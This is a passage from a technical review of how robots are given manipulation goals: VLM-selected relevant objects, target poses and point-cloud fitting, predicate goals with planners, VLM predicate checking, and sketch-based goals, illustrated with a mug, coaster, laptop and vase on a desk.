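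Suppose someone demonstrates the mug job twice, with the same instruction. In the first demonstration the laptop is out of the way and the mug goes straight across. In the second, the laptop is in between and the mug goes round it. LGA keeps only the mug and the coaster both times, so it can't explain the detour. The system detects that the paths differ although the reduced scenes match, and gives a language model text descriptions of both full scenes. The model lists preferences $\theta_i$ that might explain the change, with a probability $p_i$ for each. The system then computes the entropy, a measure of how undecided the model is:

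$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i .$$

If the model gives "avoid electronics" a probability of 0.9 and one alternative 0.1, the entropy $H$ is 0.47 bits. With three equally likely explanations, it is 1.58 bits. The system asks the user when $H$ is above a chosen threshold; otherwise it adopts the most likely preference and puts the laptop back into the robot's view. Peng and colleagues report that the method captured people's preferences in simulation, in a user study and on a walking robot with an arm.

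This could work for the laptop, but it would probably miss the vase. If the vase is off to one side, it never changes the demonstrator's path, so the system has no unexplained detour to ask about.

### Do the prompts cover things to protect?

Objects can be relevant because the robot should move them or because it must not harm them. The table shows which kind each system looks for.

| System | What the model has to pick out | Laptop and vase |
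|---|---|---|
| MOO | Objects named in the instruction | Left out |
| RoboGround | Target object and placement area | Left out |
| Atomic Policy | Target of the current phase | Left out |
| VG-Steer | Pairs whose distance helps guide the task | Allowed but not requested |
| LGA | Features relevant to the instruction | Included if the instruction names them |
| Preference-conditioned LGA | Features relevant to the instruction and the inferred preference | Laptop included if it altered a demonstration |

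Bucker and colleagues publish their full prompt and a worked example. They ask the VLM for the most informative pairs for guiding the task, and tell it to include only clearly relevant ones. In the example, the robot has to put a can of soup in a basket, in a scene that also contains milk, butter, tomato sauce and two other groceries. The VLM's answer covers the gripper, the soup and the basket, and leaves out the other five groceries. The closest the prompt comes to protecting any object is a remark about carrying an object high enough to clear the rim of its container.

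Two of the prompt's rules would make it hard to protect the vase and the laptop even if the VLM identified them as relevant. Sub-goals may refer only to current positions, and explicitly not to initial ones, so the VLM can't write "the vase is where it started". Sub-goals also apply only at the end of a phase, so the robot could carry the mug over the laptop on the way and still satisfy them.

The tracked distances are more promising, because they apply during the phase. If the VLM chose the mug and the laptop as a pair, the system would try to reproduce the distance between them in the recording. That might keep the mug away from the laptop, if it stayed clear in the recording. But the system would also penalise distances larger than the recorded one.

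A better prompt would be easy to write. It could list every visible object and have the VLM label each one as something the robot should move, keep still, stay clear of or ignore. Current VLMs would probably label the laptop correctly, since it is common knowledge that spilled coffee can damage one. None of the systems in the table uses such a prompt.

### How the errors add up

If a VLM judges each of 12 objects correctly with probability 0.95, and its errors are independent, the probability that it gets them all right is

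$$0.95^{12} \approx 0.54 .$$

The model would have to be right about each object 99.6% of the time to have a 95% chance of producing a perfect list. Even for the five objects on the desk, 95% accuracy gives a perfect list 77% of the time. At that accuracy, GPT-4 would classify all 29 object types in LGA's simulated world correctly for only 23% of instructions, so either it was much more accurate or many of its mistakes were harmless.

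Errors may not be independent, in which case the chance of getting all 12 right could be anywhere from 40% (if no two errors ever fall on the same list) to 95% (if they always occur together). Errors caused by the prompt do occur together. A VLM asked only for the target and the destination will leave out both the laptop and the vase every time.

Some mistakes are also much worse than others. If the VLM wrongly protects the pen, the robot takes a needless detour. If it wrongly ignores the vase, the vase may end up on the floor. Suppose protecting an object costs $c$, harming it costs $C$, and there is a probability $q$ that the robot will harm it if it is left unprotected. Protection is then worthwhile when

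$$qC > c .$$

If a broken vase is 100 times as bad as a detour, the robot should protect it whenever $q$ is above 1%. This rule will make the robot protect many things that don't need protection.

### Asking the user

If a protected object is in the way, the robot can ask for permission to move it, as Zhang, Durfee and Singh's agent does. Preference-conditioned LGA already asks the user when the language model is uncertain, but a model can be confident and wrong, in which case its entropy is low and the system doesn't ask. It would be safer to also consider how much harm a mistake would do, and ask about a valuable object even when the model is fairly confident.

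The other reply is to ask the user to approve the model's selection. In the LGA study, people spent significantly less time editing GPT-4's list than writing their own, so approval seems to be quick. The study is less informative about whether approval catches mistakes, because robots performed about as well with the unedited lists as with the edited ones. Stone and colleagues also let users mark the target on a screen. They suggest this for cluttered scenes or several identical objects, but they tried it only in informal demonstrations.

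If users caught nine in ten of the mistakes in the 12-object example, the chance of a perfect list would rise from 54% to 94%. How many they catch probably depends on what they see. A user shown only "mug, coaster" has to think of the vase unprompted. The mistake would be much easier to spot in a list of everything on the desk with a proposed role for each object, because that list would include "vase: ignore".

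## How do target poses and point clouds tell a robot where objects should go?

Once someone has listed the objects that matter, they can give the robot a target for each one. The most exact kind is a target pose, which for the mug means a position on the coaster and a direction for the handle. A goal point cloud instead shows where the mug's surface should be. Neither format includes lighting, shadows or unlisted objects, so the pen no longer affects the goal. But both may specify more about the mug than the user wants, and neither specifies how it should get to the coaster.

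### A pose as a rotation and a translation

A pose describes how to get from an object's standard position to where it is now. Any rigid movement is a rotation followed by a shift, so a point $x$ on the object ends up at

$$x' = Rx + t ,$$

where $R$ is a 3×3 rotation matrix and $t$ is a vector. Hodaň, Sundermeyer and colleagues (2020), in *BOP Challenge 2020 on 6D Object Localization*, use this form in BOP, a series of public competitions in estimating poses from camera images. If an object's current pose is $T$ and its target pose is $T^*$, the robot has to apply the movement $T^* T^{-1}$, which undoes the current pose and then applies the target.

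How much an error in the angle matters depends on the size of the object. When an object turns by an angle $\theta$, a point at distance $r$ from the axis moves by $2r\sin(\theta/2)$. The ends of a 20 cm book are 10 cm from its centre, so turning it by 5° about its centre moves them by

$$2 \times 10 \times \sin 2.5^\circ \approx 0.9 \text{ cm}.$$

That hardly matters on a desk, but it could jam the book in a narrow gap on a shelf.

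### Fitting a pose to a goal cloud

A goal cloud doesn't contain a rotation or a shift, so the robot has to work them out. Let $p_i$ be points on the object now and $q_i$ the matching points in the goal cloud. The best rigid movement is the one that minimises the summed squared distance

$$\sum_i w_i \,\lVert R p_i + t - q_i \rVert^2 ,$$

where the weights $w_i$ let some points count for more than others. This has an exact solution, and Sorkine (2009), in *Least-Squares Rigid Motion Using SVD*, gives a recipe for it:

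1. Find the weighted average of each cloud, $\bar{p}$ and $\bar{q}$.
2. Subtract the averages, so that $x_i = p_i - \bar{p}$ and $y_i = q_i - \bar{q}$.
3. Compute $S = \sum_i w_i x_i y_i^\top$, a 3×3 matrix that records how the two sets of coordinates vary together.
4. Factor it by singular value decomposition (SVD) into $S = U \Sigma V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ is a stretch and $U$ and $V$ are rotations or reflections. Drop the stretch and take $R = V\,\mathrm{diag}(1, 1, \det(VU^\top))\,U^\top$.
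5. Set $t = \bar{q} - R\bar{p}$, which moves one centre onto the other.

The determinant in step 4 is 1 or −1. It is −1 when the closest fit would be a mirror image, which no robot can produce by moving an object. In that case, the change of sign gives the best true rotation. Lawrence, Bernal and Witzgall (2019) use only linear algebra to prove that this rotation is optimal in *A Purely Algebraic Justification of the Kabsch-Umeyama Algorithm*.

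The recipe works only when it is known which point matches which. When the matches are unknown, a common method is iterative closest point (ICP), which pairs each point with its nearest neighbour in the other cloud, fits a movement, applies it and repeats. ICP can produce a bad fit if the clouds start far apart or if the scene contains other objects of a similar shape. *Asset-Centric Metric-Semantic Maps of Indoor Environments* (2025) reduces both risks by keeping only the points inside the object's mask and finding a rough overall fit before running ICP.

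Wrong matches can distort the fit badly because the errors are squared. If a robot matches the four corners of a book to their targets but gets one target wrong by 4 cm, the fitted centre shifts by 1 cm. *Disentangled Point Diffusion for Precise Object Placement* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses RANSAC to guard against this. RANSAC repeatedly fits a movement to three random pairs and counts how many other pairs agree with it to within a threshold. It then keeps the movement that the most pairs agree with and refits it to those pairs by SVD.

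Fitting a 3D model closely to the images can't make up for surfaces the camera didn't see. *OV-PEAR* (2026) generates a 3D model of an unfamiliar object and fits it to colour and depth images. In tests on a real workbench, its estimate of the object's centre was off by 2.88 cm with one view and 1.28 cm with four. A mug with an 8 cm base in the middle of a 10 cm coaster has 1 cm to spare on each side, so either error in locating the coaster would leave the mug hanging over the edge.

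### When an angle has no meaning

A full pose over-specifies the goal for a plain cup without a handle, because it includes the cup's rotation about its axis, which doesn't change how the cup looks. Suppose the cup has a radius of 4 cm and stands in the right place but a quarter turn from the target angle. If the error is measured as the distance from each point to its own target, points on the rim are 5.7 cm out of place, although nobody could see a difference.

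Hodaň and colleagues avoid this with the maximum symmetry-aware surface distance (MSSD). Let $\hat{P}$ be the estimated pose, $\bar{P}$ the true one, $V_M$ the points of the object's 3D model, and $S_M$ the set of movements that leave the object looking the same. Then

$$e_{\text{MSSD}} = \min_{S \in S_M}\ \max_{x \in V_M}\ \lVert \hat{P}x - \bar{P}Sx \rVert .$$

The formula calculates the largest distance that any point is out of place for each equivalent version of the true pose, then takes the smallest of these distances. For the plain cup, $S_M$ contains rotations all the way around the axis, so the error is practically zero.

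BOP also uses two other measures. The maximum symmetry-aware projection distance (MSPD) compares pixel positions in the image, which suits augmented reality. The visible surface discrepancy (VSD) compares only the surfaces the camera can see. If the mug's handle is hidden behind its body, VSD can give several handle directions the same error, even if the handle would touch the vase in one of them. *6-DoF Pose Estimation of Household Objects for Robotic Manipulation* (2022) considers MSSD the most relevant of the three to robotics.

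An older measure, ADI, handles symmetry by averaging the distance from each model point to its nearest neighbour in the other pose. Hodaň and colleagues object that this average can be low even when the pose looks clearly wrong. For example, if a mug's handle points the wrong way, most points still have close neighbours because they lie on the round body.

The mug on the desk isn't symmetric because it has a handle, so MSSD with the usual $S_M$ would penalise a handle pointing in a different direction from the target's, even though the user doesn't mind where it points. One fix would be to add every turn about the mug's vertical axis to $S_M$, which would then describe what the user accepts as well as what the object looks like. BOP's rules instead count an object as symmetric only if its colours match as well as its shape, and under those rules none of the household objects in the 2022 dataset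 is symmetric. This means that the direction of the label affects the error for a round can, though most people putting a can in a cupboard wouldn't care which way it faces.

Scores for pose estimation also use looser tolerances than many placements need. BOP averages its MSSD results over thresholds from 5% to 50% of the object's largest dimension. For a 12 cm mug, those thresholds range from 0.6 cm to 6 cm, and a mug placed 6 cm from its target would probably fall off the coaster.

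### Targets relative to another object

If a robot has to put a mug on a coaster, a target pose in room coordinates will be wrong once somebody moves the coaster. Defining the mug's pose relative to the coaster avoids this problem, and several methods learn such relative poses from demonstrations.

In *Neural Descriptor Fields*, Simeonov, Du and colleagues (2021) wanted a robot to hang unfamiliar mugs on a rack after ten demonstrations with other mugs. They trained a network to reconstruct whole objects from partial point clouds. For any point near a mug, the network's internal values depend on where that point lies relative to parts such as the handle and the rim. The method places a set of points around the rack in each demonstration, records these values (the descriptors) at each point, and averages them over the demonstrations. With a new mug, it searches for the pose that brings the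 descriptors at the same points closest to those averages. Because the goal is a list of descriptors rather than coordinates, it can carry over to a mug of a different shape. But the method assumes that the rack doesn't move.

Pan, Okorn and colleagues (2022), in *TAX-Pose*, let both objects move. Suppose that $T_A^*$ and $T_B^*$ are poses of the mug and the rack with the job done. Their definition counts any other pair of poses as done if a single movement $T$ gives both:

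$$T_A = T\,T_A^* \quad\text{and}\quad T_B = T\,T_B^* .$$

For each point on the mug, a network predicts where it should end up around the rack and gives that prediction a weight. The weighted SVD fit then combines the predictions into one movement of the whole mug. In training, the network learned to give the most weight to the area around the handle and the peg. The definition doesn't account for gravity, so a mug and coaster held upside down together still satisfy it. A goal for a full mug therefore also has to specify which way is up.

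Pan and colleagues assume that there is exactly one correct pose for each position of the rack, and acknowledge that their method is poorly defined when there are several. With two pegs, a single least-squares answer could fall between them. The coaster is harder because every handle direction is correct.

*Shelving, Stacking, Hanging* (2023) presents RPDiff, which produces several candidate placements, refines each one over a series of steps, and uses a separate classifier to pick one to carry out. StructDiffusion (2023) uses a written instruction to arrange unfamiliar objects into physically valid structures, so the user doesn't have to supply a pose for each object.

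TAX-DPD, a method by He and colleagues, also handles several valid placements. It first samples a rough location from candidates spread across the scene. Then it generates a goal cloud there by diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, and fits a pose to the result. A whole cloud is useful because mugs of different shapes have no obvious common reference point for the six numbers that would specify a rigid mug's pose. In simulation with a single mug shape, a version that generated poses directly did about as well as the cloud version, at 97% and 98%. With varied, unfamiliar mugs and racks, the pose version fell to 89% and the cloud version only to 95%.

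Methods like this can learn a range of acceptable placements. If the demonstrations show the mug's handle pointing in many directions, the model can learn that all of them are acceptable. But the model then selects the placement, and TAX-DPD has no input that lets a user specify one, such as the left-hand peg.

*Planning from Point Clouds over Continuous Actions for Multi-object Rearrangement* (2025) splits jobs with several objects into a sequence of relative placements, each of which applies one rigid movement to one object. With only two cameras, the system could lose track of objects that moved out of sight, so for its training data it moves each object's original point cloud by the recorded amount instead of scanning the object again.

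### Goal clouds for cloth, rope and sand

The six numbers of a pose can't describe how cloth is folded, so the natural format for a cloth target is a goal point cloud, which can show the shape directly.

*DefFlow* (Singh, Orozco and colleagues, 2026) trained policies to bring rope, sand and cloth into a given shape. The network receives the current and goal point clouds and predicts how every point on the gripper and the material will move next. The system then calculates the joint angles needed to produce the predicted gripper motion. The training data came from nearly 7,000 randomised tasks in simulation, with goals labelled in hindsight.

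For cloth, the researchers compared their method with an adaptation of DeformerNet, an earlier system that grasps the material once and then steers it towards the goal shape. They say DeformerNet can only reach shapes that need a single grasp and a lift, usually of anchored tissue in surgery. The new method brought the cloth to within 3 cm of its goal in 49% of trials, compared with 33% for the adapted DeformerNet.

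The 3 cm limit applies to the average error over all the points, so a trial can pass despite a large local error. If a tenth of the cloth is 20 cm out of place and the rest is perfect, the average is 2 cm. A trial can also fail when most users would be happy with the result, such as a towel hung neatly over a rail but 5 cm too far to the left.

He and colleagues used a more practical test, in which a simulated robot had to hang a cloth with two holes on one of two hangers. A trial succeeded if the rod of a hanger passed through a hole. TAX-DPD succeeded in 78% of trials and TAX3D, an earlier method designed for soft objects, in 50%. Both methods predicted a goal cloud and passed it to the same learned policy, because fixed approach paths are unreliable for an object that changes shape as it moves.

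Sand has the same symmetry problem, because its grains are interchangeable. Comparing each grain with its own target position would penalise a perfectly shaped pile if its grains had swapped places. Singh and colleagues therefore compare whole shapes, for example by measuring the overlap (intersection over union, or IoU) between the actual and target piles. Their method averaged 64% IoU, compared with 59% for the best alternative.

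Success rates for all these methods depend heavily on what the researchers counted as success.

| Method | Task | Success | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Descriptor Fields | New mugs, bowls and bottles, starting upright (simulation) | 87–91% | Stable grasp, then stable contact with the rack or shelf |
| Neural Descriptor Fields | The same objects, starting in any pose (simulation) | 58–78% | The same |
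| TAX-Pose | New mugs on a rack, starting upright (simulation) | 96% | Stable grasp, then mug stable on the rack |
| TAX-Pose | New mugs on a rack (real robot) | 54% | Peg through the handle |
| RPDiff | Mugs, books and cans (simulation) | 88% | Object correctly placed at the end |
| TAX-DPD | Mugs, books and cans (simulation) | 97% | Object correctly placed at the end |
| TAX-DPD | Electrical connectors (real robot) | 80–100% | Plug in its socket, which takes millimetre accuracy and 1–2° |
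| TAX-DPD | Cloth on a hanger (simulation) | 78% | Rod through a hole |
| DefFlow | Cloth draped round an object (simulation) | 49% | Average error under 3 cm |

The connector results are the most impressive because the tolerance is tight. On one tall connector, errors averaged 1.7 mm and 2.0° in successful attempts, while failed attempts averaged 6.9 mm and 8.8°. TAX-Pose failed all 20 attempts with that connector because small angular errors at its base became large errors at the gripper, much as they do at the ends of the book.

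### Where the target comes from

Few people could type in a rotation matrix for a mug, so the target has to come from somewhere else.

The relative methods above need someone to demonstrate the task, typically 10 to 20 times. Fewer demonstrations give worse results. On simulated mug hanging, Neural Descriptor Fields succeeded in 46% of trials after one demonstration, 70% after five and 88% after ten. TAX-Pose succeeded in 77%, 90% and 96%. A new kind of placement needs new demonstrations. Setup also takes work. For the connectors, He and colleagues tuned the camera positions and manually set the 3D boxes that separated each part from its surroundings.

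A manufacturer's **CAD model** gives the exact 3D shape of an object and makes its symmetries easy to find. Hodaň and colleagues point out that for manufactured goods, the model often exists before the object is made. That suits a factory, but few people have a CAD file for their mug. They could scan it, though transparent and very shiny objects are harder to scan. The model doesn't specify where the object should go, so someone still has to choose the target pose.

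A generative model can propose a target from the scene or from an instruction. This takes the least effort at the time of use, but the user then has to check the proposal or trust it.

A user could set a target pose with a virtual object, for example by dragging a see-through copy of the mug across a 3D view of the desk and onto the coaster. This needs no demonstrations, but the robot still needs a 3D view of the scene and a model of the mug. A mouse moves in only two dimensions and a pose has six, so the software would have to help, perhaps by keeping the copy upright and resting on a surface. Unless the interface has an "any direction" option, the goal will also include whichever way the handle happens to point, even if the user doesn't care about it.

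### What a target pose leaves out

Even a perfect target pose doesn't specify how the robot should hold the object. *Execution-Aware Pre-Execution Ranking for Grasp-Conditioned Robotic Placement* (2026) adds a virtual copy of the object to the scene's point cloud at the requested pose, but it still has to rank the possible grasps for that target before the robot moves. Neural Descriptor Fields and TAX-Pose instead learn the grasp as well as the placement from demonstrations. In the mug demonstrations for Neural Descriptor Fields, the gripper held the mug by its rim, which would put a gripper finger in the liquid if the mug were full.

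A target pose also doesn't specify the route an object should take. Simeonov and colleagues note that their method yields poses, not trajectories, and they leave the path to a standard motion planner. Such a planner looks for a path without collisions, so it may well choose one that passes 20 cm above the laptop.

A pose also leaves out forces, weight and friction, which affect how hard the robot should grip. *Is Image-based Object Pose Estimation Ready to Support Grasping?* (2025) encountered this problem when simulating grasps, because the BOP datasets give objects' precise dimensions but not their weights or friction coefficients. A pose doesn't specify whether the mug is full or empty, either.

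The last gap, and the easiest to close, is that the goal doesn't constrain unlisted objects. Batra and colleagues allow a geometric goal to cover only some of the objects in a scene. A user who doesn't care where the pen ends up can leave it out, and can protect the vase by listing its current pose as its target. But if nobody thinks to list the vase, the goal doesn't require the robot to leave it in place.

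## When is it better to state relations than exact positions?

Unlike a target pose in room coordinates, the statement "the mug is on the coaster" stays correct if somebody moves the coaster, and it allows any handle direction. A predicate goal is a set of such statements, all of which must be true at the end. Huang, Agia and colleagues (2024), in *Points2Plans*, write it as

$$\mathcal{G} = g_1 \wedge g_2 \wedge \dots \wedge g_M ,$$

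where each $g_i$ is a statement about particular objects and $\wedge$ means "and". For the desk, the list might be:

- on(mug, coaster)
- upright(mug)
- full(mug)
- not stained(desk)
- at_start(vase)

If the goal doesn't list the pen, the pen may end up anywhere, provided that unlisted statements can be either true or false. In *Contextual Graph Representations for Task-driven 3D Perception and Planning*, Agia (2021) notes that a goal can restrict only some properties of some objects, but he also applies the closed-world assumption to goals, which makes every unlisted statement false. That assumption works for describing the current scene. In a goal, it would make on(pen, desk) false, so the robot would have to clear the pen off the desk.

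The laptop isn't on the list either, because these statements describe only the final state. A rule about the whole path needs temporal logic.

### Testing a statement

Batra and colleagues list three ways to test a predicate. A program can check positions against a threshold, such as whether the bottom of the mug is within 5 mm of the top of the coaster. A neural network can classify the scene. In a simulator, the program can read a stored value, such as whether a microwave is on.

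Geometric rules are easy to inspect but hard to generalise. Batra and colleagues point out that "on" means something different for a cup on a table than for a clock on a wall. A rule that requires support from below would not count the clock as being on the wall.

*VisualPredicator* (Liang, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) defines predicates as short Python programs that combine rules with questions to a VLM. The program for "holding" first checks the gripper's fingers and returns false if they are open. Otherwise it crops the image to the robot and the block, and asks the VLM whether the robot is holding the block. Because the arm may hide the object, the VLM also gets the previous image and the robot's last action. A version without VLM questions couldn't reliably tell from object poses whether a jug was inside a coffee machine.

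### The same desk as a pixel target

Suppose the user photographs the finished desk in the morning, and by the afternoon the coaster is 15 cm further left. A planner that matches only the mug's pixels will put the mug on bare desk. One that matches the whole picture will also try to move the coaster back. The test for on(mug, coaster) uses the coaster's current position, so the goal is still correct. Turning the mug's handle by 90° changes the picture but doesn't affect any statement on the list.

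Relations can also cover arrangements that have little in common visually. *BEHAVIOR* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2021) defines 100 simulated household activities in BDDL, a goal language that includes phrases such as "for all" and "for some pairing". *Embodied Agent Interface* (2024) gives the example of putting two apples in two jars, one in each, where either apple can go in either jar. With four of each, there are $4! = 24$ acceptable pairings, and a goal image shows only one.

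### When the relations hold and the result is wrong

A user who wants a neat place setting might write left_of(fork, plate), right_of(knife, plate) and on(fork, table). These relations still allow a fork 30 cm from the plate, at an angle and with its prongs towards the diner.

The pose of a fork lying flat is described by three numbers, two for its position and one for its angle. The relation left_of restricts only one of them, and only to a range. The user could add near(fork, plate) and parallel(fork, knife), but each needs a tolerance, perhaps 2 cm for the first and 5° for the second. With enough relations, the user has specified a set of poses relative to the plate, in a less convenient form. A photograph of a good place setting would be easier to make.

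Relations therefore suit jobs where the user would accept nearly any arrangement that satisfies them. They also suit some jobs that need precision, if the objects themselves prevent imprecise placement. Batra and colleagues observe that a test for a key in a lock needn't mention the key's angle, because the key can reach the right position only at the right angle, whereas the fork can lie on the table at any angle.

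### Preconditions and effects

To plan with predicates, a robot needs to know what each action requires and changes. Preconditions are statements that must be true before an action, and effects are the statements it makes true or false. In the notation of Liang and colleagues, if $s$ is the set of statements that are true now, then after an action

$$s' = (s \cup \text{EFF}^+) \setminus \text{EFF}^- \quad\text{provided that}\quad \text{PRE} \subseteq s .$$

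Placing the mug on the coaster might require holding(mug) and clear(coaster). It adds on(mug, coaster) and removes both preconditions. If the pen is lying on the coaster, clear(coaster) is false, so the planner looks for an action that makes it true. It finds this plan:

1. Pick up the pen.
2. Put the pen on the desk.
3. Pick up the mug.
4. Put the mug on the coaster.

The robot did not need to be told that the pen was in the way. If the vase were on the coaster instead, at_start(vase) would conflict with on(mug, coaster), and the planner would correctly find no plan.

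This kind of planning leaves out what happens during an action. *ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) explains that planners typically assume the robot's controllers achieve each action's effects perfectly, which lets them ignore intermediate states. Step 4 is therefore the same action whether the mug goes over the laptop or round it. The planner also assumes the vase stays put unless an action's listed effects include moving it, although a real arm might knock it over.

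Huang and colleagues' Points2Plans replaces hand-written action effects with a learned model. Given point clouds of the objects and a proposed action, the model predicts how the objects will move and how likely each predicate is to be true afterwards. The planner picks the grasps and placements that maximise the product of the goal predicates' probabilities, and the robot acts if that product exceeds a threshold such as 90%. With three equally likely goal predicates, each would need a probability of about 96.5% to reach 90%.

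The researchers trained the model on more than 36,000 random single actions in simulation. On a real robot that had to pack several objects into a tight space without collisions, the system solved over 85% of the tasks, compared with 50% for the next best version. The planner also rejects plans in which a predicate such as Blocking(bowl, cup) is likely to be true at any step. It checks only the states between actions, so it would miss a mug passing over a laptop during an action.

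### Reading predicates from images

A robot with a camera has to work out which relations hold in the scene. *SORNet* (Yuan, Paxton and colleagues, 2021) describes a network trained to help with this, which takes an image of the scene and a separate picture of each object to look for. It produces a list of numbers for each object, and small classifiers use these to judge relations such as left_of. On computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, it was right 99.0% of the time for familiar combinations of shape and colour, and 98.2% for new ones. The accuracy of an earlier model, MDETR, fell from 85.0% to 59.6%.

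Relations are harder to check in household scenes than in block stacking. Merler and colleagues had five open VLMs answer yes-or-no questions about predicates for a planner. The system solved 46% of block-stacking tasks but only 5% of simulated household tasks. VLMs that chose the actions themselves solved 9% of the block-stacking tasks and 34% of the household tasks. Even the strongest models were less than 90% accurate on household predicates such as "next to", "open" and "reachable". An episode can need 120 answers, and one wrong answer can ruin the plan. If each answer had a 99% chance of being right and errors were independent, the chance of getting all 120 right would be about 30%.

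*SYMBOLIZER* (Azirar, Ajanovic and Blum, 2026) did much better on the same benchmark. Its VLM first lists the objects, then fills in a form that allows only valid predicates about them. With a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the system solved 92%, 88% and 40% of the easy, medium and hard household tasks. But it was given the household scenes as text descriptions instead of images, so these results don't show that it can interpret the scenes visually.

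The separate tests of scene reading are more informative. The table gives F1 scores for a larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. F1 combines missed and false items into one score, where 1 is perfect. All the goals came from text.

| Scene | Objects | Predicates | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of blocks | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.944 |
| Photographs of cooking tasks | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Photographs of a disk-stacking puzzle | 0.943 | 0.886 | 0.710 |
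| Simulated kitchen | 1.000 | 0.851 | 1.000 |

The model had to turn each of the puzzle's goal instructions, such as moving all the disks to the rightmost peg, into a list of which disk goes on which. Some of the errors may come from the benchmark, since its human labels for predicates such as "clear" are inconsistent.

All these systems start with a fixed list of predicates, while Liang and colleagues have a VLM invent new ones. The VLM proposes code to distinguish successful actions from failed ones, based on examples of both. The system keeps the predicates that best predict when actions will work, and favours simple sets. It solved nearly all test tasks in five simulated settings, about as many as a planner with predicates written by experts. *ExoPredicator* (2025) also has a VLM propose candidates, then keeps those that make it easier for the planner to find plans similar to successful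 demonstrations.

Both methods select predicates that help with planning, so the predicates may not cover everything the user cares about. For example, whether a fork looks neat beside a plate doesn't affect any later action, so a predicate for neatness wouldn't help with planning and may not be selected. Without that predicate, a user would have no way to ask for a neat table.

### Who decides what "on" means

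Whoever writes the test for "on" decides which outcomes count. For example, a robot might have to put a mug with a base 8 cm across on a round coaster 10 cm across. The table shows how far apart their centres can be under three plausible definitions of "on".

| Definition of on(mug, coaster) | Largest offset | Relative area of allowed positions |
|---|---|---|
| The whole base is over the coaster | 1 cm | 1 |
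| The centre of the base is over the coaster | 5 cm | 25 |
| The mug touches the coaster | 9 cm | 81 |

Most users mean something close to the first definition. A planner that also minimises movement tends to stop as soon as the test passes, at the edge of the allowed area. Under the third definition, it could leave a full mug tilted, with one side of its base on the coaster's rim. Maximising the predicate's probability, as Points2Plans does, may help if the classifier is more confident about well-centred mugs.

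A test can also be too loose because it measures the wrong thing. Batra and colleagues suggest that checking a cup's height may be enough to tell whether it is on its saucer, if nothing else nearby could raise it to that height. But if the goal is to put a mug on a coaster, and the desk also has a notebook as thick as the coaster, a robot could pass the height test by putting the mug on the notebook.

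The right tolerance also depends on the objects. Batra and colleagues note that a book may go anywhere on a table, but a flower has to go inside a narrow vase. They suggest that a robot could be expected to infer suitable thresholds from general knowledge. This would be safer than optimising for a published threshold, provided the robot interprets "on" as the user does.

Correcting a goal so that a planner can solve it can also make the goal less accurate. Azirar and colleagues tested an earlier system, ViLaIn, which uses a language model to correct its description of a problem when the planner can't solve it. On photographs of blocks, two rounds of correction lowered the F1 score of the goals from 1.000 to 0.802, though corrections helped on some other tasks. Azirar and colleagues attribute the losses to the process optimising for a solvable problem rather than an accurate one. The planner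 could then report success on a goal that the user never set.

### From instructions to predicates

Srivastava and colleagues partly addressed Batra and colleagues' worry that predicates suit machines better than people. They gave freelancers with no background in logic a visual tool for assembling goals from blocks. The tool allowed only meaningful combinations, so nobody could require a table to be cooked, for example, and a button checked whether the goal was feasible. The freelancers earned \$15 per definition, or roughly \$20–30 an hour, which implies that each definition took 30 to 45 minutes. That is reasonable for building a benchmark but far too slow for asking a robot to move a mug.

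People can also state goals in ordinary language and have a model translate them. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025) found that most models struggled to turn instructions into fully correct problems in PDDL, the standard language for planners. Translating only the goal is easier. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) tested six models from 2025 on 90 goals that colleagues had written in plain English for video games and standard planning problems. The models translated 92% to 96% of the goals correctly.

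Half of those goals could not be expressed with the available predicates, and the correct response was to say so. The models wrongly produced a goal for two to four of these 45. An earlier prompt had led to many more such errors. Balyo and colleagues reduced them by listing reasons why a goal might be inexpressible.

The instruction "Put the mug on the coaster, but don't carry it over the laptop" can't be fully translated into statements about the final state. If a model returns only on(mug, coaster), the planner will accept it, and the robot may carry the mug over the laptop while following the plan perfectly. *LLMs as Planning Formalizers* (2025) makes the broader point that a file a planner can read and solve may still not match what the person wanted. It would help to show the user the translated goal in plain words, along with any part of the instruction that the model had to leave out.

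## What does a rough drawing of the finished scene communicate?

A scene sketch lets the user show roughly where the fork goes in a place setting. Relations between objects were too loose to specify a neat setting, and a photograph requires somebody to lay the table first. The user also chooses what to draw. For the mug job, they might draw the edge of the desk and a mug on the coaster, but leave out the mug's handle and the pen.

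In *RT-Sketch*, Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues (2024) trained a policy to take rough drawings as goals and tested it in about 400 trials on a real robot. They note that an earlier comparison found photographs better than drawings for specifying goals, but no policy in that comparison had been trained on drawings.

### Making 80,000 drawings from 500

To learn to follow drawings, a policy needs examples that pair a robot's actions with a drawing of the result. The researchers had about 80,000 recordings of people steering a robot by remote control, but no drawings to go with them. They got the drawings in four steps:

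1. They picked 500 final frames at random and traced the tabletop, the drawers and the relevant objects in black lines, leaving out the robot's arm.
2. They took a network that could already turn photographs into line drawings and fine-tuned it on those 500 pairs.
3. The network drew the last frame of every recording, and that drawing became the recording's goal. This is hindsight labelling with a drawing in place of a photograph.
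4. The policy learned to copy the recorded actions, given the goal and the six latest camera images.

People draw the same scene in different ways, and the network shouldn't lose points for choosing one of them. Its original training set had five drawings of each photograph, by different people. One term of the training loss therefore compares the network's drawing $\hat{g}$ only with the closest human drawing $g_k$:

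$$\min_{k} \lVert \hat{g} - g_k \rVert_1 .$$

During training, the researchers randomly replaced some of the line drawings with coloured drawings, edge maps (outlines extracted by a filter) or the original photographs, so that the policy would work with different amounts of detail.

### Drawings against words and photographs

Sundaresan and colleagues compared this policy with RT-1, an earlier policy that takes written instructions, and with a policy that had the same design as the drawing policy but took only photographs as goals. All three were trained on the same recordings. They tested each policy on six skills, such as moving one object near another or opening a drawer, in 15 set-ups per skill.

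The main measure of error was the distance in pixels between the centre of the moved object and its place in a reference photograph. The researchers also counted trials with excessive retrying, in which the robot kept handling objects after it should have stopped. The table shows the average error, with the share of trials that had excessive retrying in brackets.

| Test | Written instruction | Drawing | Photograph |
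|---|---|---|---|
| Move one object near another | 5.43 (0%) | 3.49 (6%) | 3.89 (33%) |
| Knock an object over | 7.39 (0%) | 5.36 (13%) | 5.63 (40%) |
| Stand a can or bottle upright | 7.84 (6%) | 5.08 (0%) | 4.18 (27%) |
| Move an object among distractors | not tested | 4.78 (13%) | 7.95 (67%) |
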